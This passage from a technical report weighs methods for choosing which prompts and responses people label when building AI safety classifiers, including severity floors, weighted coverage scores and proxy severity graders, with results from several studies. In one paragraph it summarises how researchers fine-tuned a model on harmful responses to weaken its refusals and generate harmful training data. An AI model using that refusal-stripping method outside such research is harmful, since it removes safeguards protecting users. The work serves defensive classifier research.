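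The developer can set separate floors for levels and topics instead of for every combination. That reduces 55 floors to 22, and a label for a severe cybercrime prompt counts towards both the severe floor and the cybercrime floor. But all the severe labels might come from a few topics. The developer can also set floors only for severity and use a diversity rule to cover the topics, though the rule works only as well as the embedding separates topics.

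### When the pool cannot fill a floor

If self-harm prompts are as rare as Markov and colleagues found, a pool of 10,000 raw prompts would contain only about four, too few to meet a minimum of 20. The developer can lower the minimum, collect more data or generate the missing items.

Yin and colleagues generated responses for BingoGuard, a safety classifier that also predicts severity. They had 18,109 harmful queries and needed responses at each of their four severity levels, but ordinary language models tend to refuse such queries. They therefore trained a model on about 300 harmful responses from existing datasets, which was enough to weaken its refusals, and had it answer the queries. Other models rewrote each answer at the four levels. Human annotators checked whether the rewritten answers matched their levels and kept between 273 and 502 per level.

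These checked answers then served as training examples for a separate generator at each level. The generators produced further responses, which were labelled with their generator's level without another human check. This method required a few hundred human judgements per level instead of thousands.

They also replaced easy examples with harder ones. After training a first classifier, they looked for generated responses that it wrongly labeled safe and put those into the training set. They checked the replacements with two other safety classifiers and kept the original example if all three labeled its replacement safe. One round of this raised the detection rate on their own test from 75.9% to 79.2%.

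That test has 988 responses with human-checked levels. The table shows the percentage that each classifier flagged as harmful. GPT-4o is a general model from OpenAI. ShieldGemma and WildGuard are earlier safety classifiers.

| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
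| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 75.5 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |

BingoGuard beat the next best classifier by 5.3 percentage points at level 2 but by only 2.4 at level 4, where the others already did well. At assigning severity levels, it had an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 78.4, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five examples. Part of its success may come from the test, which Yin and colleagues built from the same set of checked answers they used to train the generators, although they kept the two portions separate.

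The results are weaker evidence for floors than they may appear. Leaving out the severity-prediction task changed the overall detection rate by only 0.3 points and slightly improved the average on other benchmarks. The training data still included responses from several levels, so this comparison doesn't show what the range of levels contributed. The data for detecting harm also excluded level 1 responses. In early tests, including them had helped on the paper's own benchmark but hurt on others, possibly because other developers' policies count such mild responses as safe.

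Generation is also limited as a way to meet the minimum for severe items. The generators learned from a few hundred examples per level, so they can produce many variants of known harms but may not produce a subtype missing from the examples. Yin and colleagues also took their queries from existing datasets, so their method doesn't supply rare prompts. A developer who uses generated items to meet part of a minimum should report them separately from collected items, since 20 generated severe items and 20 found in real traffic give different information about what users ask.

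## Fifth view: put severity into the coverage score

A floor guarantees each severity level a minimum number of labels, but it treats all items in a level alike and gives the developer no basis for choosing that number. The developer can instead use a single score, giving each item a severity weight and looking for the set of items with the highest weighted coverage. Each label then goes to the item that adds most to the score. The first example of a new severe harm is labeled before the first example of a new kind of rude remark, but the sixth near-copy of a severe request may be labeled after both.

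A single score can also use a classifier's probabilities for each severity level. Suppose the classifier gives a request a 30% chance of being severe and a 70% chance of being moderate. With weights of 100 and 10, the request's expected weight is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. With floors, the developer would have to assign the request to one level or the other.

The drawback is that the same weight has different effects in different coverage scores.

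### Weighted facility location

Weighted facility location multiplies each pool item's similarity to its nearest chosen item by the item's severity weight, then adds up the results:

F(S) = Σ over pool items i of [ w_i · max over chosen items j of s(i, j) ].

In the running pool, the severe level accounts for 10,000 of the 46,000 units that F could reach if people labelled everything, or about 22%, but its share of the labels can be much smaller. Suppose again that the minor items form 700 groups of ten exact copies, the moderate items form 290 such groups, and the severe items form 20 subtypes of five exact copies, with all groups and subtypes unrelated to one another. The first label adds 5 × 100 = 500 units in a severe subtype, 100 in a moderate group and 10 in a minor group. A developer who always takes the label with the largest gain will cover all 20 severe subtypes, then all 290 moderate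 groups and finally 190 of the minor groups. A second label in a severe subtype adds nothing, so the severe level gets 20 of the 500 labels, or 4%. Without weights, each group of ten adds 10 units and each severe subtype only 5, so no severe item gets a label.

In version one of the hundred-item example, C gets one of the first two labels if its weight is above 9, the number of items in B. In version two, with a similarity of 0.99 within clusters, any weight above 1 makes the severe login request the best choice in A, provided the proxy has rated it as severe. If the 90 requests have identical embeddings, they tie whatever the weight.

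The falling gains are an example of submodularity. A score F is submodular if, whenever a set S is part of a larger set T, adding a new item v to S raises the score at least as much as adding it to T:

F(S ∪ {v}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {v}) − F(T).

If no weight is negative, weighted facility location meets this condition, and adding an item never lowers the score. For such scores, the greedy method is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score, the same guarantee as for a DPP's log-determinant. At each step, adding all the items in the best k-item set to the current set would close the gap between the two sets' scores. Because of diminishing returns, those items' separate gains add up to at least the gap, so the best single item closes at least 1/k of it. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

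This guarantee is too loose to ensure that the selection covers rare harms. The best selection in the running pool scores 40,900, so a greedy result could satisfy the guarantee and still fall short by about 15,000 units, more than the severe level's entire 10,000. In this pool, though, the greedy result is the best one, because the groups are unrelated. A developer can learn more from checking how many of the severe level's units the chosen set covers than from the guarantee.

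Real near-copies differ slightly, and a large weight magnifies the difference. If the similarity within groups is 0.98 and the severe weight is 100, a second label in a severe subtype adds 100 × 0.02 = 2 units, while the first label in a minor group adds 9.82, so the selection stays the same. With a severe weight of 1,000, the second label adds 20 units, and all 100 severe items get labels before any minor group does.

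### Weighted k-center

In k-center selection, the weight multiplies a distance instead of a share of a sum:

r_w(S) = max over pool items i of [ w_i · min over chosen items j of d(x_i, x_j) ].

To keep this weighted radius at r, the developer needs a chosen item within r/w_i of every item i. A severe item with a weight of 100 therefore needs a chosen item within one hundredth of the distance allowed for a minor item with a weight of 1.

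A minor item unrelated to anything labelled has a weighted distance of √2, or 1.41. With a weight of 100, a severe item exceeds that once it is more than 0.014 from its nearest label (a cosine similarity below 0.9999). This almost forces the selection of every severe item that isn't an exact copy of a labelled one, starting with the most isolated. When a severe and a minor item are equally isolated, even a weight of 1.1 puts the severe one first. In version one, any weight above 1 gets C one of the first two labels, whereas facility location needs a weight above 9.

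The rule has an unexpected advantage in version two. If the greedy method starts at a random item, that item is an ordinary login request 89% of the time. With a similarity of 0.99, the severe request then has a weighted distance of 14, more than any item in B or C, so it gets the second label, and a classifier would have both requests to compare.

The proof that the greedy method stays within twice the best radius fails when weights differ. The same steps then give only a factor of one plus the ratio of the two weights involved, which can be 101 here. To restore the factor of two, the developer can guess a radius R and repeatedly take the heaviest item whose weighted distance to every chosen item exceeds 2R. If two chosen items shared a ball in the best solution, the lighter one would have been within 2R of the heavier one, so the procedure would have skipped it. The developer then searches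 for the smallest R that needs no more than k labels.

### Severity in a DPP

A DPP can include severity by changing the lengths of the vectors. Kulesza and Taskar give each item a quality factor q and define the table entries as L_ij = q_i s_ij q_j. The probability of a set Y is then proportional to

(∏ over items i in Y of q_i²) · det(S_Y),

where S_Y contains the similarities. The factor enters squared because the determinant is a squared volume.

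Suppose C has a quality factor of 3, every other item has a factor of 1, and the developer draws two labels. With exact copies, the 810 pairs from A and B keep a total weight of 810, the 90 pairs from A and C weigh 810, and the 9 pairs from B and C weigh 81. C's chance of a label rises from 11% to 891/1,701, or 52%. The same factor helps less in version two, where the severe login request competes with 89 copies and its chance rises from 1% to 9%.

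*E$^2$DT* (2026), which selects experience for training robots to handle objects, instead puts the square root of quality into the table, so quality counts only once. A quality of 3 then raises C's chance to 27%. To make a severe item count 100 times as much as a minor one, a developer would set q to 10 in Kulesza and Taskar's formula and to 100 in *E$^2$DT*'s.

Revising the weights takes little work in either case. *Determinantal Point Process Approximation under Positive and Negative Dependence* (2026) separates the table into a quality part with N numbers and a diversity part with N(N − 1)/2. For the running pool, that means 10,000 quality factors and about 50 million similarities, and the similarities stay the same when the quality factors change.

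The table compares the labels that each rule gives to the running pool, with a similarity of 0.98 within groups and weights of 1, 10 and 100. The k-center run starts from a severe item. The DPP rows are approximate averages.

| Rule | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted facility location, greedy | 190 | 290 | 20 |
| Weighted k-center, greedy | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| k-DPP, weight counts once | 216 | 258 | 26 |
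| k-DPP, weight enters squared | 84 | 338 | 78 |

With the same weights, the severe level gets between 20 and 100 labels, depending on the coverage score. Weighted k-center gives 110 labels to second copies of moderate requests before it labels any minor group, although these labels can't reduce the weighted radius. A developer should therefore choose the coverage score first, set the weights for that score, and check the resulting counts before paying anyone to label.

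### GIST: a utility score with a minimum distance

Instead of multiplying severity into a distance or similarity, a developer can add the two. Fahrbach, Ramalingam and colleagues (2025), in *GIST*, study the objective

f(S) = g(S) + λ · div(S),

where g is a utility score with diminishing returns, div(S) is the smallest distance between any two chosen items, and λ sets how much that distance counts. GIST stands for Greedy Independent Set Thresholding. Severity weights could supply the utility, with g(S) as their sum over the chosen items, but Fahrbach and colleagues didn't test this use.

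They chose the smallest distance because a set containing copies can still score well on other diversity measures. If a developer adds up all the pairwise distances instead, each copy of a remote item adds its full distance to everything else. The smallest distance drops to zero when the set contains two identical items. But it is harder to optimise, because adding an item can reduce it. Two items at positions 0 and 2 on a line are 2 apart, and adding one at position 1 halves the smallest distance. A greedy method based only on f can therefore choose a very poor set, and in a test on 1,000 random points it did worse than GIST at every budget.

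GIST avoids the problem by fixing the distance first:

1. Choose k items greedily for utility alone, with no distance requirement.
2. Take the two items that lie farthest apart as a second candidate set.
3. Fix a distance threshold d. Repeatedly add the item with the largest gain in utility among those at least d from everything chosen, until there are k items or none qualifies.
4. Repeat step 3 for a range of thresholds, each slightly larger than the last.
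5. Return the candidate set with the highest f.

If each threshold is 10% larger than the last, 32 thresholds are enough. For the running pool, this takes about 160 million distance calculations, which is still a small computation.

The result is worth at least about half of the best possible f. The argument resembles the one for k-center. Let d* be the smallest distance between items in the best set, and set the threshold just below d*/2. Each item that GIST picks rules out the items closer than this threshold, and these include at most one member of the best set, since two would be less than d* apart. Each member of the best set can therefore be matched with a different GIST pick that added at least as much utility as that member would have added at the time. From this, Fahrbach and colleagues show that GIST gets at least half the utility of the best set, with about half its smallest distance.

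They also prove that guaranteeing more than 0.5584 of the best score is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do much better unless P = NP. If the utility is a plain sum of weights, as it would be with severity weights, the guarantee rises to about two thirds, which no fast algorithm can exceed either.

A plain sum of weights gives an all-or-nothing result in the running pool. Without a distance requirement, GIST takes all 100 severe items and 400 moderate ones, for a utility of 14,000 and a smallest distance of 0.2. With a threshold above 0.2, it takes one item from each severe and moderate group and 190 minor ones, for a utility of 5,090 and a smallest distance of 1.41. The second set scores higher only if λ is above about 7,300. Below that, the selection does nothing to limit redundancy, because one pair of near-copies lowers div(S) as much as hundreds of pairs do. Using weighted facility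 location as the utility would avoid this, since near-copies add little to it, but the guarantee would fall back to one half.

The thresholds also make GIST sensitive to scoring mistakes within a group. In version two, GIST picks the severe login request first if it has the highest severity score. If the proxy gives a higher score to an ordinary login request nearby, GIST picks that one, and any threshold above 0.14 then rules out the severe request.

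Fahrbach and colleagues tested GIST on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a first network on a random 10% of the images and used it to compute embeddings and an uncertainty score for every image. They then used each method to choose a subset in one go, and trained a new network on each subset. The table shows each new network's accuracy in percent, averaged over three trials. "Uncertainty only" takes the images the first network was least certain about. "Uncertainty minus similarity" subtracts a penalty for similar images. The last two columns add GIST's distance term to each of these scores.

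| Share of images chosen | Random | Uncertainty only | k-center | Uncertainty minus similarity | GIST, uncertainty | GIST, uncertainty minus similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.27 | 65.97 | 66.70 | 66.52 | 66.89 | 67.23 |
| 50% | 71.05 | 72.33 | 73.09 | 72.69 | 72.67 | 73.14 |
| 70% | 73.70 | 74.49 | 74.24 | 75.24 | 75.41 | 75.32 |
| 90% | 75.16 | 75.10 | 74.97 | 75.84 | 76.12 | 76.03 |

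The better version of GIST came first at every size tested, from 30% to 90%, but it beat the best other method by at most 0.53 points and sometimes by only 0.04. Adding the distance term to the uncertainty score helped every time. At 30%, uncertainty alone did slightly worse than random selection.

These results provide limited guidance for safety labelling. The smallest subset was 30% of the images, while the running example's budget covers only 5% of the pool. Accuracy over 1,000 classes also doesn't show how a method handles one rare, serious class. In *Introducing GIST*, Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach (2026) say the method is meant for typical training and not for fine-tuning, where much safety data is used.

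### What happens when the score has no diversity term

Selecting items by quality alone tends to pick similar ones repeatedly, according to *PaDGAN* (2020), which uses a DPP to generate varied engineering designs. A developer who labels the items with the highest severity scores, without considering diversity, risks the same problem. In *Data-DPO*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this can do.

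They selected training examples for a model that answers questions about images, from a dataset of about 186,000 examples covering 187 tasks. Their method sums three scores, each between 0 and 1. The preference score predicts how much one training step on a batch containing the example would reduce the model's loss on it. The quality score comes from another model's rating of the example on a five-point scale. The diversity score is one minus the example's highest cosine similarity to any example already chosen. The table shows results with 10% of the data, where 100 is the average performance of a model trained on all of it.

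| Selection | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 92.33 |
| Preference and quality | 93.25 |
| Diversity only | 95.12 |
| Random | 95.30 |
| Quality only | 98.96 |
| Preference and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| All three | 102.63 |

Selecting by the preference score alone did three points worse than selecting at random. Sun and colleagues say this is because the score favours examples the model picks up quickly, which may concentrate the selection in a narrow region of easy examples. Adding diversity improved the result by almost seven points, while adding quality barely helped.

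But a score without diversity can still do well. Quality alone comfortably beat random selection, while diversity alone did about as well as random. The differences may also include a lot of noise. Each figure seems to come from a single run, and random selection's score rose from 92.96 with 5% of the data to 95.30 with 10%, then fell to 93.82 with 15%.

None of this was safety data. A severity score could resemble either of the two scores. It would resemble the preference score if a classifier rated one explicit style of request highest, so that the top 500 were mostly variants of that style. That seems likely enough that a developer should check the top-ranked requests before relying on the score alone.

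The scale of the scores matters when a developer adds them together. Sun and colleagues kept all three between 0 and 1. If a developer replaced the quality score with severity weights of 1, 10 and 100, a diversity term of at most 1 could never move a minor item ahead of a moderate one. Diversity would only break ties between items of the same severity.

### When a weight can replace a floor

A weight sometimes produces the same labels as a floor. In the running pool, with a similarity of 0.98 within groups, weighted facility location gives one label to each of the 20 severe subtypes for any severe weight between 2 and about 490. A floor of 20 with a good diversity rule inside it covers the same subtypes.

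No weight can reproduce a floor of 30. With a weight below about 490, a second label in a severe subtype adds less than a new minor group, so the severe level gets 20 labels. Above that, each of the 80 remaining severe items adds more than a new minor group, so the severe level gets 100. At the turning point they all tie, and the number of severe labels depends on how the software breaks ties. If the copies are exact, no severe subtype gets a second label within this budget, even with a very large weight, because the weight multiplies a gain of zero.

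A developer could still want 30, because a second label on a similar item helps average out disagreement between annotators, whereas a coverage score usually assumes that one label is enough. A weight in a k-DPP also only changes probabilities. With a quality factor of 100, C gets one of two labels 99.9% of the time, while a floor of one guarantees it a label.

Floors and weights also respond differently when the pool changes. With a severe weight of 15, a severe subtype adds about 74 units and a moderate group adds 98. All 20 severe subtypes still get labels in the running pool because 500 labels are enough to cover them and every moderate group. If next month's pool contains 600 moderate groups, labeling them uses the whole budget and no severe item gets a label. A floor of 20 would still reserve 20 labels for severe items. If 20 new severe subtypes appear, a weight of 100 covers them automatically,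 while the floor stays at 20 until somebody raises it.

When severity scores are wrong, weighted facility location can waste more labels than a floor, but a floor can miss more of the real severe subtypes. Suppose the proxy wrongly scores 100 scattered pieces of garbled text as severe. Each piece then adds 100 units to the weighted facility location score, slightly more than a moderate group adds, so all 100 get labels. The 20 real severe subtypes still get a label each, since each adds 492 units. A floor of 20 limits the waste to 20 labels. But if greedy k-center fills the floor and breaks ties at random, about 11 of those labels go to garbled text, and only nine of the 20 subtypes get one.

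Missed severe items are a stronger argument for weights. If the proxy rates one severe subtype as moderate, the subtype still gets a label because it adds 49 units, more than a minor group does. Under floors, the same mistake moves the subtype out of the severe stratum, and it loses its guarantee. A weight doesn't help if the proxy rates the subtype as minor, because the subtype then adds only about 5 units and ranks below the ordinary minor groups. How often a proxy makes each kind of mistake therefore matters more than the choice between the two rules.

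### Value judgements and extreme scores

Severity weights express a moral judgement as a number. On Ji and colleagues' scale, a single death can be rated moderate, so weights of 10 for moderate harm and 100 for severe harm imply that ten such deaths count as much as one mass-casualty event. Many people would reject that ratio, and a developer might not want to defend it in public.

The objection matters less in practice when the selection barely depends on the exact severity weights. In the running pool, people who disagree about whether a severe item should count 20 or 400 times as much as a minor one would still label the same groups under weighted facility location. A developer can test this by running the selection with several sets of weights. If the selection hardly changes, nobody has to settle the argument. If it changes a lot, the developer at least knows which items the disagreement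 affects. The selection is more likely to change with weighted k-center or a DPP.

Extreme scores are a more practical problem. Suppose an attacker sends 300 variants of one request, with a similarity of 0.98, and the proxy gives each a weight of 10,000. Once the first variant has a label, each of the others still adds 200 units, twice as much as a whole moderate group, so all 300 get labels before any moderate group does. With a weight of 100, each further variant would add only 2 units, and only the first would get a label.

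Small errors can also add up because severe weights are large. If the proxy gives every minor item a 1% chance of being severe when the true chance is zero, each item's expected weight rises from 1 to 1.99. This adds almost 7,000 units to the minor level, two thirds of the severe level's total.

The simplest protection is to cap the weight of each item. A developer can also cap the total weight. In their test on random points, Fahrbach and colleagues counted the average weight of the chosen items only up to a fixed limit. This limit preserves the diminishing returns that the guarantee depends on. A separate cap for each attack or topic would stop the 300 variants from taking 300 labels, but the developer would first need to recognise that the variants belong together.

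## Can severe items be found before people label them?

Floors and severity weights require a developer to estimate severity before labelling, which works fairly well for explicitly harmful prompts but badly for responses. Selection by k-center or DPP favours severe items only if they lie apart from the rest in the embedding, and whether they do is largely untested.

### Three recent severity scales

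A developer can get a severity estimate by describing the levels to a language model and asking it to pick one. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for its models' responses. Their scale combines how bad a harm could be with how likely it is:

| Level | Rough description |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst plausible harm is small, or harm is extremely unlikely |
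| Low | The worst harm is moderate, and it is unlikely |
| Moderate | The worst harm is moderate, with a real chance of happening |
| High | The worst harm is severe, or a moderate or severe harm is likely |

A response that could contribute to a catastrophe but almost certainly won't fits both the first row and the last. The grading model has to identify the main type of harm and choose a level from 0 to 3 based on its likelihood and severity, with no fixed rule for such cases. The top level also includes likely moderate harms, which could make up much of the data selected to meet a floor meant for rare catastrophes. A developer who wants such a floor should probably have the model rate severity and likelihood separately.

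Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), researchers at Microsoft, used human labels instead. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, annotators graded 1,250 prompts and their responses as Safe, Low, Medium or High, separately for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The grade depends heavily on how much detail a text contains. One response graded High gives safety advice for bondage equipment, and one graded Medium explains how a thumbscrew breaks bones. Neither would come close to severe on Ji and colleagues' scale, where a severe harm affects whole groups of people.

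The third scale comes from *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,801 harmful requests that combine text and an image. GPT-4o scored each request from 0 to 10 by the harm it would cause if carried out. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 mean irreversible but non-fatal harm, and 7 to 10 mean fatal or catastrophic harm. A single death is therefore in the top group on this scale, while Ji and colleagues can rate it moderate. Even a proxy that predicted one scale perfectly would put many items in the wrong stratum of another.

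### How far people and models agree

None of the three studies reports how often people agree about severity, although Hu and colleagues had two annotators independently label 571 of their records and two more reviewers settle the disagreements. Yuan and colleagues had three to five people review each comparison, but on a different scale, from unsafe to safe. BingoGuard still provides the best figures on severity. Its annotators agreed only moderately, and if people disagree that often, no proxy can match every annotator.

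Shi and colleagues report the highest figure for agreement between people and a model. They recruited 35 annotators, who each labelled 20 random items, and compared GPT-4o's severity levels with the majority vote. The two matched 93.9% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90. A majority vote removes much of the noise in individual judgements, so these figures aren't comparable with agreement between two people.

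The test was also easier than searching a real pool. About 31% of the requests were severe, compared with 1% in the running pool. GPT-4o scored only the versions that stated the harmful intent openly. Versions that used euphemisms, or paired harmless text with an image that made it dangerous, inherited the open version's score. This keeps the benchmark consistent, but someone searching user traffic has only the disguised version to score.

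The wording of a request can change how a model judges it. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same details of an electrical circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material. It answered when the request was phrased as an engineering problem and refused when the request asked how to light the material at a distance. The test measured refusal rather than severity scoring, but a severity proxy that reads only prompts could also misjudge a request because of its wording.

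Hu and colleagues tested two models as graders, using Microsoft's public definitions of the severity levels. The table shows how the models did on the 344 prompts that people graded High. The last column is the share of GPT-5's High grades that people agreed with.

| Category | High prompts | Found by DeepSeek V3.1 | Found by GPT-5 | GPT-5's High grades that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 96 | 76% | 77% | 69% |
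| Sexual | 108 | 48% | 82% | 95% |
| Violence | 106 | 67% | 82% | 71% |
| Self-harm | 34 | 91% | 94% | 89% |
| All | 344 | 66% | 82% | 78% |

GPT-5 grades these prompts well enough to be useful, but annotators wrote them to fit the definitions, which probably made them easier to grade than ordinary traffic.

Both models did much worse on responses. People had graded only seven responses High, six for sexual content and one for violence, and neither model graded any of them High. Adding graded examples to the instructions sometimes helped with the violent response, but never with the other six. Even on the simpler question of whether a response was harmful, GPT-5 found only 48% of the harmful labels people had assigned, and 77% of the harmful labels it assigned were wrong.

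Most of the misses involved text with an educational, medical, historical or fictional frame. Most of the false alarms involved safe text that mentioned something harmful, such as a refusal or advice for someone in crisis. There were only seven High responses, and the annotators had detailed internal guidelines that the models didn't see. The bondage example suggests that some of the disagreement was about definitions. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a grader that works on prompts will work on responses.

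### Prompt severity is a poor guide to response severity

Models grade the severity of prompts fairly well, but those grades don't work for stratifying responses, because a response is usually less harmful than its prompt. In 61% of Hu and colleagues' 1,250 pairs, the response was less harmful than the prompt. In 36% it had the same level, and in 3% it was more harmful.

Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 got a less harmful response, 83 got one at the same level and 8 got a worse one. The 36% overstates how often the severity of a harmful prompt carries over, because 364 of the 447 matching pairs are safe prompts with safe responses.

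At most six of the 344 High prompts got a High response, because at least one of the seven High responses followed a Medium prompt. If a developer reserved 100 response labels for answers to High prompts, on average fewer than two of those answers would be High, and most of the rest would be refusals or safe redirections. A safety classifier needs some examples of safe answers to dangerous prompts, but a severe floor filled with them would not provide the severe examples it is meant to guarantee.

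Prompt severity works better as a coarse filter. All seven High responses followed prompts with at least some harm, so a developer looking only for the worst responses could have skipped the 396 safe prompts. The filter would have missed 32 milder harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 Low and 3 Medium. The thumbscrew explanation was one of these, because its prompt only stated that the device was an instrument of torture.

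These proportions don't describe ordinary traffic, because the prompts were written to cover the levels fairly evenly. They also depend on the model. Hu and colleagues ran six other models on 600 public prompts, and the share of responses worse than their prompts ranged from 3.5% for GPT-4.1 to 9.7% for Grok 4. GPT-5 graded these responses, so the figures are rough. Shi and colleagues also found no simple link between the severity of a request and the chance of a harmful answer. Across their models, 31% of answers to low-severity requests were harmful, compared with 23% for medium severity and 24% for high.

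Whether to stratify by the severity of prompts or of responses depends on what people will label. If they will write the responses used for fine-tuning, the developer should stratify by prompt severity, because no response exists yet. For a reward model or a classifier that reads responses, the developer should grade the responses, even though the graders for responses are weaker.

### What proxy errors do to a floor

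Suppose the proxy has 80% recall, so it flags 80 of the 100 severe items in the example pool. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 others, or 198 items. Only 80 of the 278 flagged items, or 29%, are then severe.

If the developer reserves 100 of the 500 labels for flagged items and picks those items at random, about 29 of them will be severe. The other 400 labels go to items drawn at random from the 9,722 that the proxy didn't flag. These 9,722 include the 20 severe items that the proxy missed, of which an average of 0.8 will be labeled. The total of about 30 severe items is still six times what a random sample of 500 would give.

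The false-positive rate matters more than recall here, as the table shows.

| Recall | False positives | Items flagged | Severe labels from a floor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 278 | 29 |
| 100% | 2% | 298 | 34 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 130 | 62 |
| 80% | 8.6% | 931 | 9 |

The last row uses the highest rate consistent with GPT-5's results on Hu and colleagues' prompts. GPT-5 gave 78 wrong High grades. That is only 1.7% of its decisions about whether a prompt belonged at High in a particular category, but it made four such decisions per prompt, and the errors could have affected up to 78 of the 906 prompts below High. More than half of those 906 were Low or Medium, so the rate would probably be lower in a pool of mostly harmless traffic.

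The problem is worse for rarer harms. With only four severe items in the pool, the same 80% recall and 2% false-positive rate would give about three true flags and 200 false ones. A floor of 100 would then yield one or two severe labels.

Misses also tend to come in groups. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2022 moderation model was weak on typos and deliberate misspellings, so it could miss most variants of an attack that relied on them. If the 20 missed items in the running pool come one from each severe subtype, the 500 labels reach about 17 of the 20 subtypes on average. If they instead make up the whole of four subtypes, the labels reach about 15, and usually at most one of those four. Raising the floor to cover every flagged item wouldn't help find those four, because none of their items are flagged.

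A diversity rule inside the floor can reach fewer severe subtypes than random picks. Suppose the proxy misses one item from each severe subtype and its 198 false alarms are scattered at random over the other groups. The flagged items then come from about 200 groups, and greedy k-center with 100 labels reaches only about half of the 20 severe subtypes. Random picks reach about 17, because each subtype has four flagged items that could be picked. If the proxy instead flags or misses whole groups of near-copies, the 278 flagged items form only about 36 groups, and k-center covers all 16 severe subtypes that the proxy found. Before choosing a rule for the floor, a developer should look at a few dozen flagged items to see which case applies.

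### Two-phase sampling and a random reserve

Two-phase sampling is a standard statistical design for this situation. In the first phase, the researcher gives many items a proxy score, which takes less effort than human labeling. In the second, they sort the items into strata by that score and have people label some items from each stratum, selected with known probabilities. The strata are therefore levels of proxy severity, and an item's true severity becomes known only once a person labels it.

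The known chances let the developer correct for proxy errors when estimating how common severe items are. In the running pool, each labelled item from the flagged stratum stands for 278/100 = 2.78 items, and each from the unflagged stratum for 9,722/400 = 24.3 items. On average the estimate is

2.78 × 28.8 + 24.3 × 0.82 ≈ 80 + 20 = 100,

which is the true number. The standard error is about 24, compared with about 43 for a random sample of 500. Most of the remaining error comes from the unflagged stratum, where finding one severe item more or less changes the estimate by 24.

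With the same design, the developer can find more of the missed items by using the proxy's score instead of a yes-or-no flag. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed items are among the 1,000 that scored just below the threshold. If the developer uses 200 of the 400 labels in that band, they would find about three of the 15. With the remaining 200 labels spread over the other 8,722 items, they would almost always miss the other five.

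Those last five are the reason to keep a reserve of random labels, which gives some chance of selection to any item that the proxy confidently scores as harmless because it is disguised or involves an unfamiliar kind of harm. But the reserve is a weak test of the proxy. Even if all 400 labels were spread at random over the unflagged items, there would be a 43% chance of finding no severe items. With 50 labels, the chance would be about 90%. Finding none in 400 would still be consistent with around 70 missed items.

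A cheaper way to check recall is to add known severe examples to the pool and count how many the proxy flags. Experts could write the examples or take them from a public dataset. With 100 examples and a true recall of 80%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This check measures recall only for harms that somebody has already thought of, so it doesn't replace labeling a random sample.

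### Searching in rounds

Instead of relying on one fixed proxy, a developer can label a batch, retrain the proxy on the results and search again. OpenAI's moderation system did this in 2022. In each round, Markov and colleagues took a random sample of user traffic, scored it with the latest classifier and filled the labelling batch from three sources:

- a random share, so that some labels still reflected ordinary traffic
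- random items that scored above a threshold for one of the harm categories
- items with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

They then weighted the selected items by the square root of the number of items with the same metadata. This resembles the square-root allocation that reaches small clusters in the hundred-item example, but it balances items across recorded attributes instead of embedding clusters.

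The test of the method started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. Each round scored 500,000 items and selected about 2,000 for labelling. The table compares the selected items with a random sample.

| Content | Random sample | Active selection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
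| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times |

So a batch of 2,000 would contain about 37 self-harm items instead of two. The last three rows are the most severe subcategories in OpenAI's taxonomy, so the search could target some kinds of severity directly. The classifiers also improved, with detection scores up to ten times as high for rare categories. In the first round, the 2022 team had little to start from and used GPT-3 to write examples of self-harm content. A current language model would probably provide better scores at that stage. The team didn't test diversity selection because of how much computation it requires.

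*Minority Class Oriented Active Learning for Imbalanced Datasets* (Aggarwal, Popescu and Hudelot, 2022) combines the two ideas for images. Its method counts the labels in each class after every round. A class with fewer labels than average can get enough new ones to reach the average, and the candidates are the unlabelled items that the current model assigns to it. Within each class, the method picks the items the model is most certain about, those it is least certain about, or a varied set chosen by k-center. If there are too few candidates, a conventional rule fills the rest of the batch.

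Applied to severity, this method acts as a minimum count for each level that adjusts as labels come in. If the first 100 random labels in the running pool are 70 minor, 29 moderate and one severe, the average is 33 per level. The next batch can then include up to 32 severe candidates and four moderate ones. A classifier with only one severe example couldn't identify many sensible candidates, so a language model's estimates would have to supplement it at first.

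Aggarwal and colleagues argue that wrong candidates are useful too, because they lie near the boundary of the rare class and help the model learn where that class ends. In version two of the hundred-item example, a wrongly flagged login request would give a classifier a useful contrasting example. Their method beat four others on three image datasets, but a typical class in those datasets made up about 1% of the images, and many serious harms are far rarer.

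*Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) deals with rarer classes and very few labels. It simulates a user who is looking for one kind of image in a large collection. The user starts with one image that matches and five that don't, then labels ten more in each of 25 rounds. After each round, a simple linear classifier estimates the probability that each remaining image matches. Showing the most probable matches first tends to produce near-copies of images the user already has, while showing the most uncertain images first produces mostly non-matches, because these are so much more common. The paper's rule is to show the least certain images among those with a probability of at least 0.5, and to use images below 0.5 only if the batch isn't full.

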